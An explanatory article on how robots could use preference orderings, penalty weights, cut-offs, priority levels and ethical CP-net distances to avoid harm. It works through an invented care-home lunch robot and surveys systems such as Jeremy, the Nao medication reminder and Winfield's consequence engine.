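# Using a preference ordering to keep robots from causing harm

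## What does it mean for a robot to rank outcomes?

A preference ordering ranks outcomes. For any two outcomes that it compares, either one is better or they are equally good. Economists and philosophers have long used such orderings to describe how people choose. Researchers in machine ethics, the attempt to build ethical choice into machines, have applied the idea to robots. A robot that can predict the results of its actions could rank those results from better to worse and refuse the actions that lead to the worst ones.

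In an invented example, a care-home robot is carrying lunch along a corridor, and a resident called Cleo is standing in its way. Cleo and two other residents, Ana and Ben, are waiting for their meals. The robot can wait until Cleo moves, sound its horn, or squeeze past her.

### Actions and their predicted outcomes

An outcome is everything that follows from an action and matters to the choice, including the action's effect on each person. The outcome of waiting includes the late lunch, the cold food and how Ana, Ben and Cleo each feel about it. The robot has to choose before any of this happens, so it relies on predictions, and one action can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. For example, squeezing past will probably go smoothly, but Cleo might fall.

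*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) gives a worked example of how a machine could choose on this basis. A robot police officer sees a hitman aim a gun at a victim. Each of the two people may end up dead, wounded or unhurt, which makes nine possible outcomes, and Hibbard gives each a value from 0.0 (both dead) to 1.0 (both unhurt). Each step from dead to wounded to unhurt adds 0.4 for the victim and 0.1 for the hitman. The robot calculates the expected value of an action by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. If it shoots, the most likely outcome is a dead hitman and an unhurt victim, which has a value of 0.8, and the expected value of shooting is 0.764. If it holds its fire, the most likely outcome is a dead victim and an unhurt hitman, which has a value of 0.2, and the expected value is 0.36. The robot shoots because shooting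 has the higher expected value.

That result depends entirely on the values and the probabilities, and somebody has to supply the values. A robot's preference ordering is a set of comparisons that its designers wrote down or that its software estimated from human judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference in the ordinary sense, as a subjective comparison made by a person or a group. The same logic also covers comparisons that match nobody's wishes, so a robot can have a preference ordering without having desires.

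### Completeness and transitivity

Completeness is one of two properties that make an ordering usable for choice. An ordering is complete when, for any two outcomes, either one is better than the other or they are equally good. People can often choose without a complete ordering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person must choose one of five objects and knows that she prefers A to all the rest, so she doesn't need to decide how B, C, D and E compare with each other.

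A gap does matter when it lies between the leading options. Suppose the lunch robot's ordering doesn't compare one frightened resident with three residents who have cold food. If the robot couldn't squeeze past, it would have no basis for choosing between sounding the horn and waiting. Hibbard separates this "don't know" from a "don't care". A voter who has studied two candidates and finds them equally suitable doesn't care which wins, while a voter who has heard of neither doesn't know which would be better. A robot can safely settle a real tie by flipping a coin, but if it treats a gap as a tie, it may leave a serious choice to chance.

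Some gaps in a ranking close with more information or more thought. Others may never close, as when someone cannot say whether the deaths of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. A designer who writes an answer to that question into a robot has made a moral decision. Hibbard replies that societies already make such comparisons when they must, for example when they divide money between education and health care. He adds that if people leave these comparisons out of a powerful machine, something other than people will end up making them.

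The other property is transitivity, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A lunch robot's ranking would violate transitivity if waiting were better than sounding the horn, sounding the horn were better than squeezing past, and squeezing past were better than waiting. Each action would be worse than another, so the ranking would have no best action.

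Philosophers have a well-known argument that such a circle is irrational as well as inconvenient. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A and pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She has her original stamp back but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will keep paying however much she has already lost, which a critic can reasonably doubt.

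Real people can break transitivity when differences are too small to notice. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each pair seems equally good, yet the first and last cups taste plainly different. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar case in which a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds a negligible amount of pain and earns him $10,000, and he can never turn the dial back. Every step looks worth taking, but he may end up in such pain that he would give up the whole fortune to return to zero. A robot that treated every barely noticeable increase in a resident's discomfort as no increase could likewise cause her severe discomfort through many small steps.

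A robot can avoid this problem by giving each outcome a single number and comparing the numbers. Its ordering is then complete and transitive because the ordering of numbers is. Hibbard points out that, conversely, any complete and transitive ordering of a countable set of outcomes (one whose members could be put in a numbered list) can be written as numbers, so an engineer can store such a ranking this way without losing any of it.

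### Order and distance

An ordinal ranking gives the order of outcomes but not how far apart they are, like the finishing places in a race. A cardinal scale also shows the size of the differences, as finishing times do. Some cardinal scales, such as temperature in Celsius, allow us to compare differences but not ratios. The step from 27 to 29 degrees is as large as the step from 41 to 43, but 40 degrees is not twice as hot as 20. Lengths allow both comparisons, so 12 metres is twice as long as 6.

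If the robot could be certain what each action would lead to, an ordinal ranking would be enough, and it would take the action whose outcome ranked highest. When the robot has only probabilities, the order alone can't settle the choice, as Hibbard's hitman example shows. His nine outcomes can stay in the same order, with the best still at 1.0, while the other eight are respaced from 0.00 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01. With the same probabilities, the expected utility is now 0.0675 for shooting and 0.124 for holding fire. The robot holds its fire because that gives a 10% chance of the only outcome that now has a high value (both people unhurt), against 1% if it shoots.

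A robot that acts under uncertainty therefore needs to know the distances between outcomes. The standard method, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, measures them using choices between gambles. Suppose Cleo finds hearing the horn for certain as bad as a gamble with a 60% chance of the worst outcome on the scale and a 40% chance of the best. Then the horn lies 60% of the way from best to worst. This number is based only on her choices, so anyone who reads it as a record of how bad the horn feels is making a further claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such numbers from the older idea of utility as an amount of pleasure.

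### A ranking is not a rule

Unlike a ranking, a rule forbids or demands a kind of action without weighing its results against those of other actions. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the most famous set of such rules. If the lunch robot had the rule "never push past a resident", it could rule out squeezing past before predicting any outcomes. A robot with only a ranking has to predict the outcome of each action, and it will accept any kind of action whose predicted outcome ranks above those of the alternatives.

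A ranking also compares outcomes only with each other, so it doesn't show whether any of them is bad. Even if all of the robot's options are terrible, one of them still comes first. To call an outcome bad, the designer needs a fixed point of comparison as well as the ranking. Philosophers have proposed comparing the outcome with its not happening, or with some neutral state of affairs.

### From Bentham's arithmetic to machine ethics

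The idea that one could add up the good and bad results of an action is usually traced to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, which he published in 1789, he listed seven things that affect the value of a pleasure or pain:

- its intensity
- its duration
- how certain it is
- how near it is in time
- the chance that more of the same will follow
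- the chance that the opposite will not follow
- the number of people it reaches

He then gave a procedure in which we start with one person whom the act affects. We value each pleasure and pain that the act produces at first, then those that come later, and subtract the pains from the pleasures. We repeat this for everyone else affected and add up the results. The total gives the act's good or bad tendency for the whole community.

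Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he offered it as a model of the ideal calculation and thought people could usually rely on the general tendencies of actions, known from past experience. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) nevertheless argues that, for Bentham, giving up calculation meant giving up rationality.

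In 1909 Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences, because nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Many economists adopted this approach.

Machine ethics revived the idea of summing pleasure and displeasure, because machines are good at arithmetic. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, took Bentham's "moral arithmetic" as evidence that a machine can compute ethics, and they had already turned it into a program called Jeremy. They admitted that the machine would first need a scale for the intensity and duration of each person's pleasure or displeasure, but a person following the theory would need one too. That is fair, but a fast computer answers only the complaint that the calculation takes too long, not Pareto's complaint.

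The Andersons did not think that the sum was the whole of ethics either. Their *Scientific American* article, *Robot Be Good*, opens in an assisted-living facility where two residents want the television remote. The robot gives it to the one who missed her programme the day before. This is a matter of fairness, which a total of today's pleasure would leave out. The Andersons also concede in the article that the theory can lead to sacrificing one person to benefit the majority. They valued the theory as a demonstration that at least one plausible ethical theory can be computed.

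### The lunch robot's sum

The lunch robot can do a small version of Bentham's arithmetic, but its designers count only displeasure, which is how bad an experience feels to the person who has it. They score it from 0 (not bad at all) to 100 (as bad as the scale allows), and each score must cover the whole experience, including how long it lasts. All the figures are invented.

If the robot waits, lunch is late and everyone is at 30. If it sounds the horn, Ana and Ben get their food nearly on time and are at 5, but the noise frightens Cleo, who is at 60. If it squeezes past, all three are at 5, unless Cleo falls, which has a 2% chance of happening and would put her at 100.

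| Action | Probability | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Sound the horn | 100% | 5 | 5 | 60 | 70 |
| Squeeze past, no fall | 98% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Squeeze past, Cleo falls | 2% | 5 | 5 | 100 | 110 |

To compare the actions, the robot needs the expected displeasure of each one: the displeasure of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. Waiting and the horn have one outcome each, so their expected totals are simply 90 and 70. For squeezing past the calculation is 0.98 × 15 + 0.02 × 110 = 14.7 + 2.2 = 16.9. (Adding up the three residents' scores takes for granted that 30 for Ana is as bad as 30 for Ben.)

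A robot that minimises the expected total will therefore squeeze past Cleo. The risk of a fall adds only 1.9 points to the 15 that the action would score if it were safe. With these scores, the robot would prefer squeezing past to sounding the horn until the chance of a fall reached about 58%.

Yet squeezing past is the only one of the three actions that could injure anyone. The designers treated the fall as serious. Cleo's 100 is the highest score available, and the fall ranks last among the four outcomes in the table. Squeezing past still ranks first because the robot ranks actions by their average results and the fall is rare.

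## How can a ranking rule out a harmful action?

The lunch robot's ranking puts squeezing past Cleo first, and a ranking doesn't mark any option as unacceptable. To make the robot refuse that action, the designers have to add something, such as a penalty for any outcome that contains an injury, a limit on how bad an outcome may be, a rule that safety takes priority over everything else, or a comparison with a separate ethical ranking.

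### Penalty weights

A penalty weight is a number that designers add to an outcome's badness score for containing a specified harm. If they give a fall a penalty of *W*, the expected score of squeezing past rises from 16.9 to 16.9 + 0.02 × *W*. The horn scores 70, so squeezing past scores worse than the horn only if 0.02 × *W* is more than 53.1. *W* must therefore be above 2,655, over 26 times the worst score on the displeasure scale.

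Suppose the designers choose a penalty of 2,700. Squeezing past then scores 70.9, so the robot sounds its horn instead. The care home later lays a non-slip floor, which cuts the chance of a fall from 2% to 0.2%. The expected displeasure of squeezing past is now 15.19 and the penalty adds only 5.4, so the robot squeezes past. To stop it, the designers would need a penalty above 27,405. The necessary penalty keeps growing as the fall becomes less likely, so no finite penalty works for every probability.

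It may be reasonable for the robot to give less weight to a less likely fall. But a penalty doesn't forbid the action, even if the designers meant it to. The robot will risk a fall whenever the expected reduction in displeasure is greater than the penalty multiplied by the chance of a fall.

Whether the penalty is large enough also depends on what else the robot can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training neural networks to care for others, notes that a forbidden action only has to score below the best permitted one. Here the best permitted action is sounding the horn. With a penalty of 2,700, squeezing past scores lower than sounding the horn but higher than waiting, which scores 90, so the robot would squeeze past if the horn broke. Preventing that takes a penalty above 3,655. Each extra resident waiting for lunch raises the required penalty by 1,250,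 because squeezing past saves each of them 25 points.

An infinite penalty would exclude any action with some chance of a fall, but the robot couldn't tell a 1% risk from a 90% risk because both would score infinity. A very large finite penalty has a milder version of this problem. If the penalty is 1,000,000, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated chance of a fall changes the score by 100, which is more than waiting does.

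The right size for the penalty is even harder to find in reinforcement learning, where a machine tries actions and learns from the numerical rewards that follow. The penalty has to outweigh everything the machine could gain over a long series of steps. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Nangue Tasse and colleagues work out the penalty from properties of the environment, including how much the machine can control what happens. They aim for a penalty under which the behaviour that earns the most reward is also the least likely to end in an unsafe state.

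### A cut-off

A cut-off is a level of badness beyond which the robot excludes an action whatever its benefits. Suppose the lunch robot excludes any action with a possible outcome of 80 or worse for someone, and then picks the lowest expected total from what remains. The worst possible score is 30 for waiting, 60 for the horn and 100 for squeezing past. That leaves waiting and the horn, and the robot sounds its horn because 70 is less than 90. It would do the same if the chance of a fall were 0.2%. (The "consequence engine", a robot controller that simulates actions before it chooses one, uses a related filter.)

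Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, connect this kind of limit with duty-based ethics, which classes actions as permissible, impermissible or obligatory. They suggest that an action is permissible if it is one of several that satisfy all the constraints, and obligatory if it is the only one. With a cut-off of 80, waiting and the horn are both permissible. Lowering the cut-off to 50 would also exclude the horn, making waiting obligatory.

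A cut-off of 80 has no meaning until the designers tie it to a particular outcome, because scores based on choices between gambles have no natural zero or unit. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) explains that we can multiply all such scores by a positive number and add a constant without changing any choice based on expected values. If we double every resident's score and add 50, the robot's three actions keep their order, but the worst score for waiting is now 110, so a cut-off of 80 excludes all three. The designers therefore need a fixed point, such as pain that needs a doctor. They don't need to know the distances between outcomes, since an ordinal ranking is enough if it places each outcome above or below that point.

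Even a well-chosen cut-off can produce odd results for scores near it. An action that left Ana, Ben and Cleo all at 79, for a total of 237, would pass, while one that left Cleo at 80 and the other two at 0 would fail.

A larger difficulty is that almost any action could cause harm. The horn might startle Cleo so badly that she falls, and if the designers include that outcome, the cut-off excludes the horn too. The designers could tell the robot to ignore outcomes below a certain probability. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) similarly proposed limiting the risk of breaking an ethical law. With a 1% limit, the robot would not squeeze past if the chance of a fall was 2%, but could if it was 0.2%.

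### When every option exceeds the cut-off

Suppose Ana has diabetes and missed breakfast, so waiting would now put her at 90. Cleo has turned up her hearing aid, so the horn would put her at 85. Squeezing past still carries a 2% chance of a fall at 100. Every action now has a possible outcome of 80 or worse, so the cut-off excludes all of them. Doing nothing is also excluded, because it is the same as waiting.

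The robot needs a fallback rule, and the obvious ones lead to different actions. If it picks the action whose worst-affected person fares best (the worst-off rule), it sounds the horn, because 85 is the lowest of the three worst scores. If it picks the action least likely to exceed the cut-off, it squeezes past, because squeezing past has a 2% chance of exceeding the cut-off and the other two actions are certain to. This second rule selects the action that the designers introduced the cut-off to prevent, even though the rule seems sensible.

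The designers could also give the robot another option, such as calling a nurse. That helps only if the nurse arrives before Ana becomes ill, so the robot has to predict the result of this option too.

### Priority levels

Designers can also give safety its own priority level. A lower concern then counts only when the options tie on every higher concern. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

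Suppose the lunch robot's first concern is the chance of injury and its second is the expected total displeasure.

| Action | Chance of injury | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 90 |
| Sound the horn | 0% | 70 |
| Squeeze past | 2% | 16.9 |

Waiting and sounding the horn tie on the first concern, so the robot compares their totals and sounds the horn. It would reject squeezing past even if the chance of a fall were one in a million.

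Shakerinava and colleagues explain why no penalty weight could do this. They describe strict priority with an axiom called "Safety First": any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. This conflicts with the continuity axiom, which ordinary expected utility depends on. Continuity requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Cleo made this kind of comparison in judging the horn to be as bad as a 60% chance of the worst outcome. Under Safety First, no gamble is exactly as good as the horn, because a gamble with any chance of a fall is worse than the horn and a gamble with no chance of a fall is better.

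A single number for each outcome therefore can't represent strict priority. Hausner showed in 1954 that a list of numbers can, if we compare the lists entry by entry, from the first, and stop where they differ. Unlike an infinite penalty, a list still lets the robot prefer a 1% risk of harm to a 90% risk.

But exact ties are rare, so the second concern would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. Suppose the robot's software estimates the chance of injury at 0.00010% for the horn and 0.00009% for waiting. The robot would wait, and everyone would get cold food because of a difference that nobody could measure.

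### Thresholds and margins

Engineers usually deal with this by adding thresholds. In 2018 Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that ethical, legal and safety requirements call for several separate scores and that adding them into one is not enough. A thresholded lexicographic ordering is one way to use separate scores. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the procedure, which starts with all the available actions and takes the concerns in order of priority:

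1. Keep the actions that meet the threshold for the current concern.
2. If none of them does, keep only those that do best on that concern.
3. Move to the next concern with whatever is left.

Suppose the lunch robot's threshold is a 1% chance of injury. If squeezing past has a 2% chance of injuring someone, it fails the threshold and the robot sounds the horn. If the chance is 0.2%, squeezing past meets the threshold, and the robot chooses it because it causes less total displeasure. This resembles what happened with the penalty weight, except that as long as some action meets the threshold, the robot won't accept a risk above 1%, no matter how much displeasure that would save.

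The procedure always leaves at least one action, even when every option is too risky. But its treatment of risk changes abruptly at the threshold. If two actions carry risks below it, such as 0.8% and 0.9%, the robot ignores the difference and compares how much displeasure they cause. If the risks are above it, such as 1.1% and 1.2%, the robot takes the less risky action, however much more displeasure that causes. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* concedes that the choice of threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

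A margin avoids the jump. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), a paper on route planning under uncertainty, describes a method that keeps every action within a small margin of the best available one, then compares those actions on the next concern. With a margin of 0.2 percentage points, the robot would compare displeasure in both cases. But a margin sets no upper limit on risk. If the safest action carried a 30% risk, the robot would accept 30.2%.

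### Teaching priorities to a learning robot

Researchers have worked on lexicographic reinforcement learning since 1998, and much of the recent work tries to make it practical. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticizes methods that require designers to fit thresholds to the scale of the rewards, which takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. It also points out that methods that check every action in turn need a fixed list of actions, whereas a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways. Its own method needs no hand-tuned thresholds and adjusts each learning step to respect the order of the goals. *COP-Q* (2026), which deals with robot control, estimates safety and reward separately. Adding the two together would not give safety priority, so the method ranks safety first and uses deliberately cautious estimates.

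In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a controller entirely from recorded data, so the machine doesn't have to try dangerous actions to learn. They first train it to minimise the expected safety cost, then improve its performance while trying to keep that cost within a budget. Another version has several levels of safety. For example, a self-driving car could put avoiding collisions above obeying traffic regulations, and both above passenger comfort. The team reports fewer safety violations and better performance than other methods that learn from recorded data under constraints.

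This priority is weaker than it sounds. Yang and colleagues enforce it in the second phase by including the safety cost in the training objective with an adjustable penalty weight, which rises when the cost goes over budget. The budget also applies to the average cost. If a fall has a safety cost of 100, a 2% chance of a fall has an average cost of 2, so a budget of 2 would allow the lunch robot to squeeze past.

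Robots that learn by trial and error may be unsafe while they are still learning. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that one well-known set of lexicographic algorithms comes with proofs that the learning eventually settles, but with no guarantee of safety before then. Action masking can address this by removing unsafe actions from the list before the robot chooses, so that safety takes priority from the start while the robot goes on learning. However, something has to recognise the unsafe actions in advance, and in some systems that part also relies on learned software.

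### Distance from an ethical ordering

The methods described so far change how the robot scores or filters its options. Francesca Rossi, Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei and Brent Venable have developed a method that instead compares two orderings, one for what a person wants and one for ethical priorities. The robot may follow the person's ordering only if the two are close enough. Loreggia and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires us to rank people's preference rankings.

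The method represents both orderings as conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) presents them as a compact way to describe preferences without numbers. A CP-net is a set of preference statements that hold when everything else is equal. A statement can depend on circumstances. For example, someone may prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat.

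Suppose the lunch robot takes its preferences from Ben, who is hungry. He wants it to squeeze past Cleo so he can eat sooner. If it squeezes past, he wants it to be quiet, but if it keeps its distance, he wants it to sound the horn to clear the way. The ethical CP-net contains two simpler preferences, for keeping a distance over squeezing past and for quiet over the horn. The robot's two choices give four possible combinations.

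| Place | Ben's ordering | Ethical ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Squeeze past quietly | Wait quietly |
| 2 | Squeeze past with the horn | Sound the horn from a distance |
| 3 | Sound the horn from a distance | Squeeze past quietly |
| 4 | Wait quietly | Squeeze past with the horn |

*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance by counting the pairs of outcomes that the two orderings put in opposite order and dividing by the largest possible number of such pairs. The result is 0 for identical orderings and 1 for exactly reversed ones. Ben's ordering reverses five of the six pairs, so the distance is 5/6, or about 0.83.

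*Building Ethically Bounded AI* (Rossi and Mattei, 2018) uses two limits. If the distance is above the first, the robot goes down the person's ordering until it finds a decision that is within the second limit of the ethical one. Suppose the first limit is 0.5 and the designers set the second to accept anything in the top two places of the ethical ordering. The robot rejects Ben's first two choices and takes his third, sounding the horn from a distance.

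This result depends on a comparison that isn't in the ethical statements. Sounding the horn from a distance and squeezing past quietly differ in both features, so "all else being equal" never applies, and the CP-net leaves the pair unranked. The horn is higher in the table because a fast version of the method puts the features in order and ranks actions by the earlier one first, which is a form of priority levels. The exact version counts the unranked pair as half a reversal, which lowers the distance to 4.5/6, or 0.75.

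Designers might still choose the fast version, because the exact one soon becomes too slow. With nine two-valued features there are 512 possible outcomes. Loreggia and colleagues found that the exact distance then took about 33 seconds to compute and the fast one 0.027 seconds. When they tested which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, the fast version was wrong about 9% of the time. They used randomly generated CP-nets because they lacked real ones, so the error rate for actual residents' preferences could be quite different. *CPMetric* (2018) describes another shortcut, a neural network trained to estimate the distance.

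The check can also fail because of the order of the features. With nine independent features, a disagreement about the first accounts for about half of the maximum distance, and a disagreement about the last accounts for 1/511 of it. If the designers put "keeps its distance from residents" last, and Ben disagreed with the ethical ordering only about that, his preferences would fall within almost any limit on distance, and the robot would squeeze past Cleo as he wanted.

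If no features depend on each other in a circle, a computer can find the best outcome quickly by taking the preferred value of each feature in turn, as *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) explains. Comparing two particular outcomes can take far longer. Loreggia and colleagues warn in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* that this delay may be unacceptable when a machine has little time to choose between two catastrophic options.

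People don't seem to give up much under this method. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, 2018) reports experiments in which following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own preferences. But Ben still has to accept his third choice out of four, so how much a person gives up in a particular case depends on how strongly the two orderings conflict.

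An ethical ordering also gives guidance after something has gone wrong. If the robot has already knocked Cleo over, an instruction never to touch a resident is no help, but an ordering can still rank stopping to call a nurse above carrying on with lunch. Philosophers use the term "contrary-to-duty obligation" for a duty that arises when someone has broken another duty. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) applies CP-nets to these obligations.

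Each of the four devices requires the designers to supply something that the original ranking doesn't contain:

| Device | What the designers must supply | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | A penalty on the same scale as displeasure | The harm becomes less likely, or the alternatives become worse |
| Cut-off | A fixed point on the scale, and a fallback | Every option exceeds it, or a remote possibility excludes a reasonable action |
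| Priority levels | An order of concerns, usually with thresholds or margins | A tiny difference in safety outweighs everything else, or the threshold is in the wrong place |
| Distance from an ethical ordering | An ethical ordering, an order of features and two limits | The crucial feature counts for little, or the ethical ordering doesn't compare the leading options |

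## What have robots built on such rankings done?

The lunch robot is hypothetical, but since the mid-2000s researchers have built or designed several systems that choose by ranking outcomes or actions. Three ran on physical robots, and in two of those another robot stood in for the human. The rest were simulations, a worked example on paper, and a program that gives advice.

| System | Year | What it does | Where it ran |
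|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy | mid-2000s | Adds up pleasure and displeasure | Advice program |
| Medication reminder | 2010 | Balances three duties to a patient | Real humanoid robot |
| Consequence engine | 2014 | Simulates each action and protects a human | Real wheeled robots |
| Verified consequence engine | 2015 | Filters actions by an order of persons | Simulated grid |
| Game assistant | 2016 | Helps, competes with or misleads a player | Real humanoid robots |
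| Blood-delivery robot | 2022 | Ranks plans by values and goals | Worked example on paper |
| Vehicle planner | 2023 | Ranks a car's possible paths by risk | Simulated traffic |
| Collective-risk planner | 2026 | Balances a car's own risk against other people's | Simulated traffic |
| Service robot with user profiles | 2026 | Decides whom to serve first | Simulated robot |

### Jeremy and the medication reminder

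Jeremy recommends an action based on a user's estimates, using a procedure described in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). The user enters each possible action and the name of each person it affects. For each person, the user picks one of five levels, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. Jeremy converts the levels to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each action, it multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. It then recommends the action with the highest total.

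According to CogSci Summaries, the Andersons' general formula multiplies intensity, duration and probability for each person. Jeremy uses a single rough estimate for both intensity and duration.

Suppose the care home's staff enter the lunch robot's three options. They treat a displeasure score of 5 as neutral, 30 as somewhat displeasurable, and both 60 and 100 as very displeasurable. Waiting then scores 3 × −1 × 0.8 = −2.4. The horn scores −2 × 0.8 = −1.6, because only Cleo minds it. For squeezing past, they enter Cleo's fall as very displeasurable but not very likely, which gives −2 × 0.2 = −0.4. Jeremy recommends squeezing past, which was also the best option in the robot's own calculation, but Jeremy's numbers are much cruder. A fright and a fall both count as −2, and a 2% chance of a fall counts as 20%, as would a 0.2% chance.

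The group thought that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow the theory better than a person could, since it would do the arithmetic strictly, favour nobody and consider every action. But they abandoned the theory because a sum can justify violating one person's rights. They turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and preventing harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so the group had a computer learn this from examples.

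The program MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option gets a score from −2 to 2 for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Its developers trained the program on four cases, with answers that reflected a consensus among ethicists. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the right answer is to accept his decision. The principle the program learned also covered the other 14 possible cases.

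That principle compares two actions and gives the ethically preferable one. The group did not use fixed weights for the duties because they thought weights were too simple to capture how duties relate. They also weren't sure that the relation was transitive. Intransitivity would cause no problem in MedEthEx, where there are only two actions and preferences can't form a circle, but it could for a robot choosing among three.

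The Andersons describe in Scientific American how they put a principle of this kind into Nao, a humanoid robot made by Aldebaran Robotics. Nao brings a patient her medicine and has to decide what to do if she won't take it. It weighs the benefit of the medicine, the harm of going without it, and her autonomy, which the robot would violate by reminding her too often or reporting her too soon. Under the learned principle, the robot should challenge her refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

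A physician first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to develop. The physician also enters the medicine's greatest benefit and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, and the results change as time passes. Suppose missing a dose would cause serious harm after eight hours. The robot might accept a refusal at first, remind the patient again as the eight-hour mark approached, and email the physician only when the patient was at risk of harm.

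The Andersons believed this was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions. It could choose among only a few actions, and it depended on the physician for its predictions of harm. The article reports no trial with patients. It also describes an imagined day for a more capable robot called EthEl, which offers residents drinks, stops to fetch a nurse for someone in distress and returns to its charger when nobody needs it. EthEl would need a more complicated principle than the one in Nao.

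### A robot that simulates its actions first

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings to predict the result of each possible action before the robot takes one. The engine runs alongside the robot's normal controller and, as Winfield explained on the robotics website Robohub, blocks the actions that turn out badly in the simulation.

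The team illustrate the idea with a robot and a human who is walking towards a hole. Each of the robot's four possible actions gets one danger score for the robot and another for the human. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
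| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least unsafe for the human. In this case, the robot moves ahead and to the right, bumping into her before she reaches the hole. This logic requires only an ordinal ranking, because scores of 0, 1 and 2 would lead to the same choice as 0, 4 and 10.

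The table has no probabilities, which would matter for the lunch robot. If the engine simulated squeezing past Cleo once, and the simulation reproduced the 2% risk exactly, there would be a 98% chance that she stayed on her feet and the engine treated the action as safe.

Winfield and colleagues experimented with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. The hole was virtual, 60 centimetres square, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. Robot H couldn't detect the hole but would turn away from anything that came close, so A could save H by getting in its way. A tracking system supplied the robots' positions, and a laptop ran the simulation.

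The engine started over every half-second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half-second. That was enough to test about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each.

For A, the team used potential functions, which give each point in the arena a value, instead of the scores from the table. One function favoured points near A's goal. A stronger one favoured points near a robot in danger, and was zero when no robot was in danger. The engine added the two, so the size of the differences between values mattered as well as their order.

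When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route, diverted H and then went on to its goal in every run. The team then added a second "human", H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of the two about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time.

A therefore saved neither in about 42% of runs, even though it could always save one that was in danger alone. In a run that the team describe in detail, the engine gave neither H nor H2 priority, and A tried to reach both and was too late for either. A succeeded in other runs because random variation in where and when the robots started sometimes made one appear to be in danger slightly earlier, and A went to that one.

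This was a real tie, so a coin flip could have settled it, but only if A had stuck to the result. A robot that flipped a new coin every half-second could waver between the two just as A did.

Winfield later judged this robot "not very" ethical in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had told him that the robot considers only the consequences of its actions, which are one kind of moral consideration. In her view, that falls short of choosing the right action all things considered. Winfield added that the robot can't justify its decisions afterwards. The Andersons had hoped robots could do so by citing an explicit principle.

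Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of no robots with even limited moral principles except the Andersons' and Winfield's own.

### Proving how the engine chooses

Experiments cover only the runs that a team has time for. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) wanted to know how the engine would choose in every case, so they rebuilt it as a program that they could model check, which means checking all of its possible runs.

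The new engine uses priority levels based on the type of actor, with humans above robots. For each action, it adds up the severity of the predicted outcomes for humans, and it keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same for robots with the remaining actions. A separate step picks, from the actions still left, the one that takes the robot closest to its goal.

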